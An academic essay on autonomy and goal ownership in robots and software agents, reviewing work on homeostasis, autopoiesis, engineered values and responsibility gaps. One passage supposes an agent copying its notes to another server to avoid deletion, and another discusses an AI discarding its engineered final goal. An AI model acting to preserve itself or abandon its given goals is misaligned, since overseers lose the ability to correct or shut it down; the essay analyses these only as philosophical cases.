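In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish two dimensions of autonomy. Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable and flexible interaction with the environment, and a system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is. Constitutive autonomy requires the system to produce and sustain its own identity, as a living cell does. The cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. The causality is circular, as in the applause, but the cell's processes run down without one another, while people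 who stop clapping in time continue to exist.

Almost any robot has some behavioural autonomy, whereas constitutive autonomy applies mainly to organisms and excludes most work on artificial agents. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo suggest that one might measure autonomy on a scale from negative feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis. Haselager's energy-managing robot would be somewhere in the middle.

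Froese and Ziemke don't accept the middle of the scale as sufficient for goal ownership. They cite Haselager's 2005 article for the claim that only systems with a self-generated identity genuinely own their goals, though his position there was less strict. Their main argument, taken from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is that a machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism has to stay active to exist, so it always has something to lose.

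A robot with a manufactured body and a regulated battery fails this test. When its battery is empty, it stops until somebody recharges it, and it remains the same robot throughout. Froese and Ziemke also discuss EcoBot-II, a robot designed to run entirely on unrefined biomass, which microbes in its fuel cells turn into electricity. It is slightly more precarious because its microbes can die. Even so, Froese and Ziemke think people imposed its need for biomass on it, and they agree with its builders that it is a "symbiosis" of microbes and robot. They do point out, though, that the microbes and the foraging could not exist without each other.

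In their view, constitutive autonomy is not sufficient either. For a system that only produces itself, every condition short of destruction is equally good. To treat some conditions as better than others, it also needs what Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to register that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and to move away from that limit. A robot that regulates its battery has a weak form of adaptivity because it responds to its falling charge, but its designer set the limit.

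This is a problem for the method Haselager favoured, because evolutionary algorithms need individuals to score and copy, and a designer has to specify at least roughly what those individuals are. Froese and Ziemke conclude that artificial evolution cannot simply turn a non-autonomous system into an autonomous one. By the same reasoning, evolving the body together with the controller wouldn't be enough. Froese and Ziemke propose that engineers instead design an environment in which an agent can form itself.

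Jonas's contrast is less sharp than it looks. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, then revive in water. A dried tardigrade is inactive much as a switched-off robot is, yet few people would say that the revived animal's goals are no longer its own. A defender of Jonas can answer that the tardigrade, unlike the robot, built the body that survived. That seems right, but it makes self-production the important condition, rather than the need to keep going from moment to moment. Froese and Ziemke concede that precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful perspective, and they ask readers to judge the proposed connection by how coherent a theory it yields.

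### Two simulated agents

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (2007), Di Paolo and Iizuka compared two simulated agents that seem to set their own goals. They intended both as models to clarify what autonomy is, and considered neither agent autonomous.

The self-instructing agent moves left or right beneath falling circles and diamonds. Di Paolo and Iizuka first evolved a neural network that made the agent catch circles and avoid diamonds when an external signal was 0, and do the opposite when it was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the external signal with the output of a circuit of two artificial neurons, which oscillates when nothing is in view. When an object appears, the circuit settles on a high or low value, depending on where it is in its cycle. As a result, the agent sometimes approached circles and sometimes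 avoided them, and it did the same with diamonds.

Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this agent is capricious or chooses its own goals, though it might look that way to an observer. The circuit could just as well be in another room and send its signal by remote control, so they had only replaced a human operator with a module. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how the whole system is organized, not a function that a designer can add to it.

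The remote-control argument is weaker than it seems. Cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, help make a person hungry. If surgeons could move those cells to another room and keep them connected by radio, the hunger would still be the person's own. A better objection is that nothing in the agent depends on which way the circuit settles, because catching a circle meets no need and missing one does no harm.

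The other agent's preferences arise from homeostatic adaptation, a method Di Paolo introduced in 2000 with simulated robots that drove towards lights. Each neuron in a robot's network had a range of acceptable firing rates. Whenever a neuron left its range, its incoming connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which made the robots drive away from the lights. This pushed neurons out of range, so their connections changed, and some of the robots eventually found the lights again, although they had never encountered this disruption during their evolution.

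In the preference experiment, each neuron had two acceptable ranges, one for approaching light A and one for approaching light B. The experimenters evolved the agent to approach each light while keeping its neurons in the matching range. They then presented both lights together 100 consecutive times, in random positions. The agent went to B for the first 25 presentations and then to A for about 35, before switching again. As it approached a light, its neurons tended to spend a high proportion of the time in the range for that light.

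To test how firm these preferences were, the experimenters restarted the agent from its state at different points in the series and varied the positions of the lights. It almost always went to B when restarted from presentation 20 and to A when restarted from presentation 50, wherever the lights were. From presentations 25 and 95, its choice depended on their positions. In another test, the experimenters swapped the lights while the agent was approaching A. If it was still far away, it turned and followed A to the new position, but if the swap came late, it went to B, which was now close by.

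No module in this agent issues instructions. Its preference depends on the state of the whole network, which its behaviour and surroundings keep changing. Di Paolo and Iizuka consider this a better way to model autonomy, and it is also closer to Haselager's idea of a goal that comes from regulating an internal condition. But a firing rate is not a vital condition like energy. When a neuron leaves its range, its connections change, but the simulated body suffers no harm. The experimenters also chose the ranges arbitrarily, and only the selection procedure connected them with the lights. Froese and Ziemke add that neurons in such a model could return to their ranges without any suitable change in behaviour. An animal's internal condition is much more closely connected to its behaviour, because the food it finds keeps it able to look for more. Di Paolo and Iizuka thought artificial autonomy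 might not require a fully autopoietic system, but left open whether a system could generate an identity at the level of its behaviour without physically building itself.

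## Responsibility, human judgements and software agents, 2010 to 2026

Haselager and his critics looked for autonomy in a system's present features, namely how it regulates itself and whether it builds its own body. In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä argued that no set of present features is enough to make a robot responsible for its actions, because it also matters how the robot acquired them. They cite Haselager's 2005 article for the difference between the two senses of autonomy, and their argument concerns the philosophical sense.

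### The objection from engineered history

Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot may not be responsible even if it is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values. Arguments against robot responsibility are usually based on a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and roboticists can answer that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by assuming from the start that the robot has every such capacity.

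They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who in 1995 described two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in all relevant respects, the difference must lie in their histories.

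Applied to robots, the argument has four steps:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent does not hold a value autonomously if it cannot get rid of the value and did not arrange to have it. Mele calls such values compelled.
3. Engineers give a robot its basic values, and the robot cannot get rid of them.
4. A robot is therefore not responsible for actions that stem from those values.

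Mele counts values as compelled even when they override no earlier ones. In his example, a devil creates an agent with fixed values already in place. This also covers a new robot, which, unlike Beth, has no earlier values to lose.

According to Hakli and Mäkelä, it does not help if the robot learns, either. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward, and it may do things that surprise its designers. But it needs an objective before it can learn anything, and the designers supply the rule that determines the reward.

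The argument does not apply to goal ownership. A baby's desire for milk is compelled in Mele's sense, yet on Haselager's account it is still the baby's own. An engineered robot could likewise own the goal of recharging without being responsible for what it does to reach the charger, just as most animals own their goals without being responsible for their actions.

The baby is also a problem for the argument about responsibility. Adults still have many of the drives they were born with, and Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. Evolution could then be a source, and much of human motivation would be compelled too. They answer that only some kinds of outside determination undermine autonomy. That may be right, but they need to explain why engineering undermines it and evolution does not. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis that examines their argument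 in detail, objects that instead of explaining this, they defend the compatibility of autonomy with determinism, which many of their opponents already accept.

### Can a designed agent be responsible?

Another of Mele's cases is closer to engineering. Diana, who can predict everything that will happen in her universe, assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom so that Ernie, the man who grows from it, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie has excellent self-control, and he performs the action after thinking it over rationally.

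Harry Frankfurt's view implies that Ernie is responsible, because it makes responsibility depend on what a person is like, not on how he came to be that way. John Martin Fischer thinks history does matter, but he reaches the same verdict. He argues that Ernie's way of making decisions is his own because Diana replaced nothing, whereas the brainwashers replaced values that Beth already had. *Artificial Moral Agency* reads Mele as also expecting compatibilists to accept that Ernie is responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who took their condition about history from Mele.

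*Artificial Moral Agency* agrees with them about Ernie and tries to supply the missing explanation. It proposes that an agent's action is not autonomous if its "causal source" is another agent's action. The causal source is the factor most strongly and reliably connected to the action. When a woman decides to go home, for example, the source is normally her decision, since she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. The source of Ernie's actions is Diana. Evolution is not an agent, so evolved drives do not threaten human autonomy. Design usually does undermine autonomy on this view, but engineers could avoid the problem by leaving enough to chance or to evolutionary forces.

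That seems to favour evolutionary robotics, but it is doubtful whether the actual experiments qualify. The thesis treats dogs as a borderline case of design because breeders selected them for human purposes. An experimenter who scores controllers and copies the best ones does much the same. Floreano and Mondada rewarded their Khepera robot for avoiding walls but did not directly reward its trips to the charger, so they seem to be the source of the first behaviour more than the second. The robot might then be autonomous in recharging but not in avoiding walls, which is strange but not absurd if autonomy can vary from one action to another.

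Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design with covert manipulation, but makes an exception for "weak" design. If designers specify a machine only in very general terms, their influence may be too slight to excuse the machine from responsibility. Courtenage leaves open whether anyone can say where that threshold lies. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) replies most directly to Hakli and Mäkelä. It argues that agents with an engineered history can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories restrict the design much more than others.

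### Could a machine give up its final goal?

Hakli and Mäkelä also assume that a robot can't get rid of the values its engineers gave it. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a sufficiently general AI could. Totschnig means an AI that, like a human being, develops an understanding of the world as a whole, including itself.

The opposing view rests on what Totschnig calls the finality argument. A rational agent judges every possible action by its final goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never choose to change it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger with an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips. It becomes far more intelligent than any human, keeps the same goal and turns the whole universe into paper clips.

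Totschnig replies that an agent has to interpret its goal, and that its interpretation will change as it learns. Bostrom's AI would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Precise technical language would not settle every such question, because scientific terms depend on theories that may turn out to be false. Early chemists, for example, thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Someone whose goal mentioned phlogiston would have to reinterpret the goal or drop it on learning that phlogiston doesn't exist.

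The argument Totschnig considers decisive is that a general AI would understand what goals are and know that a goal has no authority unless some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised.

The point about interpretation is convincing, but it shows only that the AI might pursue its goal in unexpected ways. The argument from validity doesn't establish that an AI would give up a goal it knows is unjustified. Someone terrified of spiders may know that the one in the bath is harmless and still want to get away from it. Similarly, an AI might conclude that nothing justifies making paper clips and go on making them.

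In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision‑Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) finds a different weakness in the finality argument. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by mistake. Practical systems also use shortcuts, because they can't evaluate every possible action, and a shortcut may lead them to choose an action that changes the goal. But Dennis doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. Many people would call an AI fully autonomous if it had the fixed goal of serving humanity and made paper clips for a while, then decided that the world had enough and turned to something more useful.

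If a robot could discard the values its engineers gave it, those values would not be compelled, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would not apply to it. Its new goals might still not be its own in Haselager's sense, because an AI might change its goal from making paper clips to making staples after long reflection and be no worse off if it never made either.

### Blaming a robot that does not try

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) discusses what philosophers call responsibility gaps. Programs that learn can surprise even the people who wrote them, so there may be no person who had enough knowledge and control to take the blame. On their view the robot can't take any of the blame either, even as part of a team of humans and machines, so there may be no one to hold responsible.

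In *Lack of effort or lack of ability?* (2016), Sophie van der Woerdt and Haselager studied how people judge a robot that fails at a task, either because it seems unable to do it or because it seems not to be trying. Participants attributed more agency and, to some extent, more moral responsibility to the robot when it seemed not to be trying. Their emotional reactions were weaker than those people usually have to a human who doesn't try.

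The experiment measured what people attribute to robots, which can change while the robot's own stake in the task stays the same. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to drop a cup, either by shaking its hand until the cup slips or by looking away and letting go. The robot looks lazy the second way, but it doesn't need the cup in either case. A robot that depended on its own efforts to keep going might get a low rating because it had no face and moved slowly. Discussing the common intuition that robots are not moral agents, Hakli and Mäkelä say that intuitions carry little evidential weight. The same caution applies to the intuition that a robot is lazy.

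Such judgements still have practical consequences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) that people behave differently towards things they regard as agents. For example, the owner of a cat that likes pushing things off tables learns not to leave mugs there. If people regarded language models as agents like themselves, they might trust the models with responsibilities and remove safeguards that are still necessary.

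### What a software agent has to keep in range

Software agents have no robot body, but they have considerable technical autonomy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how they read instructions, use tools, revise their plans and check their progress until they judge the task complete. A coding agent can try a repair, see that the program still fails a test and try another repair without asking anyone.

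To own a goal by Haselager's standard, such an agent would need some vital condition of its own to maintain. Working memory is one candidate. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task may have to condense its earlier notes to avoid losing track of what it was doing. Another candidate is a computing budget. The agent could switch to cheaper methods as the money ran low, and it would stop when none was left.

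Both cases resemble the mobile phone that dims its screen to save its battery. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) use a phone to argue that this kind of regulation is not enough. Engineers can make a phone send increasingly urgent reminders to charge it, but a phone that runs flat will work just as well when someone plugs it in the next day. An ordinary computer couldn't be trained by giving it electricity only as a reward, because it isn't built to act to get energy. A software agent that exhausts its budget is much like the phone, since somebody can add money and restart it from its saved notes.

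What counts as the agent also matters. The trained language model is a stored file that can serve many tasks, and failing at one of them does not harm it. A particular run of the model, with its notes and half-finished plans, is easier to destroy, because deleting the notes may end it for good. But being easy to destroy does not give a thing goals. Soufflés, an example Beaulieu and Kriegman mention, also fall apart and do nothing to prevent it.

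If an agent acted to prevent its own deletion, for example by copying its notes to another server, it would look more like an animal protecting itself. But it might do this only because it couldn't finish its assigned task without the notes. Its self-preservation would then come from the task, while Haselager's account requires the goal to come from the agent's effort to keep itself going. To tell the two apart, one would have to find out whether the agent still protected itself when no task depended on it.

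Beaulieu and Kriegman object to the idea that a machine gains something special from having a body that moves. Engineers decide what a robot can sense and do, just as they decide what an image classifier takes in and puts out. For them, being embodied means taking part in maintaining and reshaping one's own body, at the risk of destroying it. People do most of this work for robots. Under the right conditions, a program that can't move through space might therefore be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks, and Beaulieu and Kriegman don't rule out that software could have something at stake.

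Beaulieu and Kriegman illustrate those conditions with metal circuits that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew in a chemical solution. Pask supplied energy for growth only where the circuits were becoming sensitive to sound, and they developed into vibration sensors without anyone designing a part for that purpose. An image classifier will not become sensitive to temperature unless someone builds that in, even if sensing temperature would help it classify images. A software agent that could write and install its own tools would be more like Pask's circuits, because it could acquire inputs that its makers had not planned. Beaulieu and Kriegman would probably reply that its makers had still decided what it was allowed to change. They give no example of a program that meets their standard, so they are claiming only that such a program is possible.

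If they are right, Haselager's argument depends less on having a body than on maintaining it. A program's "body" could be whatever it has to maintain to continue. The argument would then not exclude software in principle, but today people maintain the computers that software agents run on.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil try to define agency without requiring life or consciousness. They distinguish systems that merely keep going by themselves from agents whose actions are authentic, which means that the actions reflect what this particular individual has experienced and learned. A self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses and directs robots to test them, keeps going by itself, but people still determine what it is for. In 2024 they judged that language models were not yet agents, and suggested adding further components to bring them closer. An agent that keeps a record of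 its past tasks and acts differently because of it has part of what they asked for. But a personal history doesn't give a system anything to lose. Two robot vacuum cleaners that have learned the layouts of different flats will behave differently, and dust matters equally little to both.

In his handbook chapter *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler adopts the philosopher Margaret Boden's proposal that a system is more autonomous the more its own experience shapes its behaviour, the more it generates its own inner mechanisms, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Machines can have all of these features to some degree. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan, and then asks what makes a life-plan the agent's own. He says that an answer would presumably require an account of the self, which he does not give. Haselager's question about goals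 therefore arises even for a system that can learn and revise its own workings.

### Who retains authority over the agent

Ferreira classes an agent as delegated if it acts under a mandate, meaning that someone has authorised it to act on their behalf and can revoke that authorisation. An agent without a mandate is autonomous. Where the agent's goals came from doesn't matter, so it can be autonomous even if somebody else gave it its goals. For example, a coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

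An autonomous agent in this sense still has an owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. Ferreira separates this power from the mandate because different parties may hold them, as when a company operates an agent that acts for a customer. Owning an agent is also distinct from goal ownership, which concerns whether the agent's goals are its own.

This definition is useful for deciding who must answer for what an agent does. It also allows an agent to become autonomous without changing. If the developer revokes the coding agent's mandate and the owner leaves it running, the same program now counts as autonomous, though its goals are no more its own than before. Conversely, a human lawyer acts under a client's mandate but has plenty of goals of her own.

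Ferreira is especially interested in personal assistants that decide for themselves when to act. Such an assistant might receive a critical warning from a system at its user's workplace, several messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Normally it should report the warning first, but not if the messages show that one of the user's children is on the way to hospital. To choose well, the assistant has to judge what matters to the user. Ferreira also wants it to monitor its own condition, which could include its budget or a failing server. But such an assistant stays in working order so that it can serve the user, whereas an animal looks for food whether or not it serves anyone.
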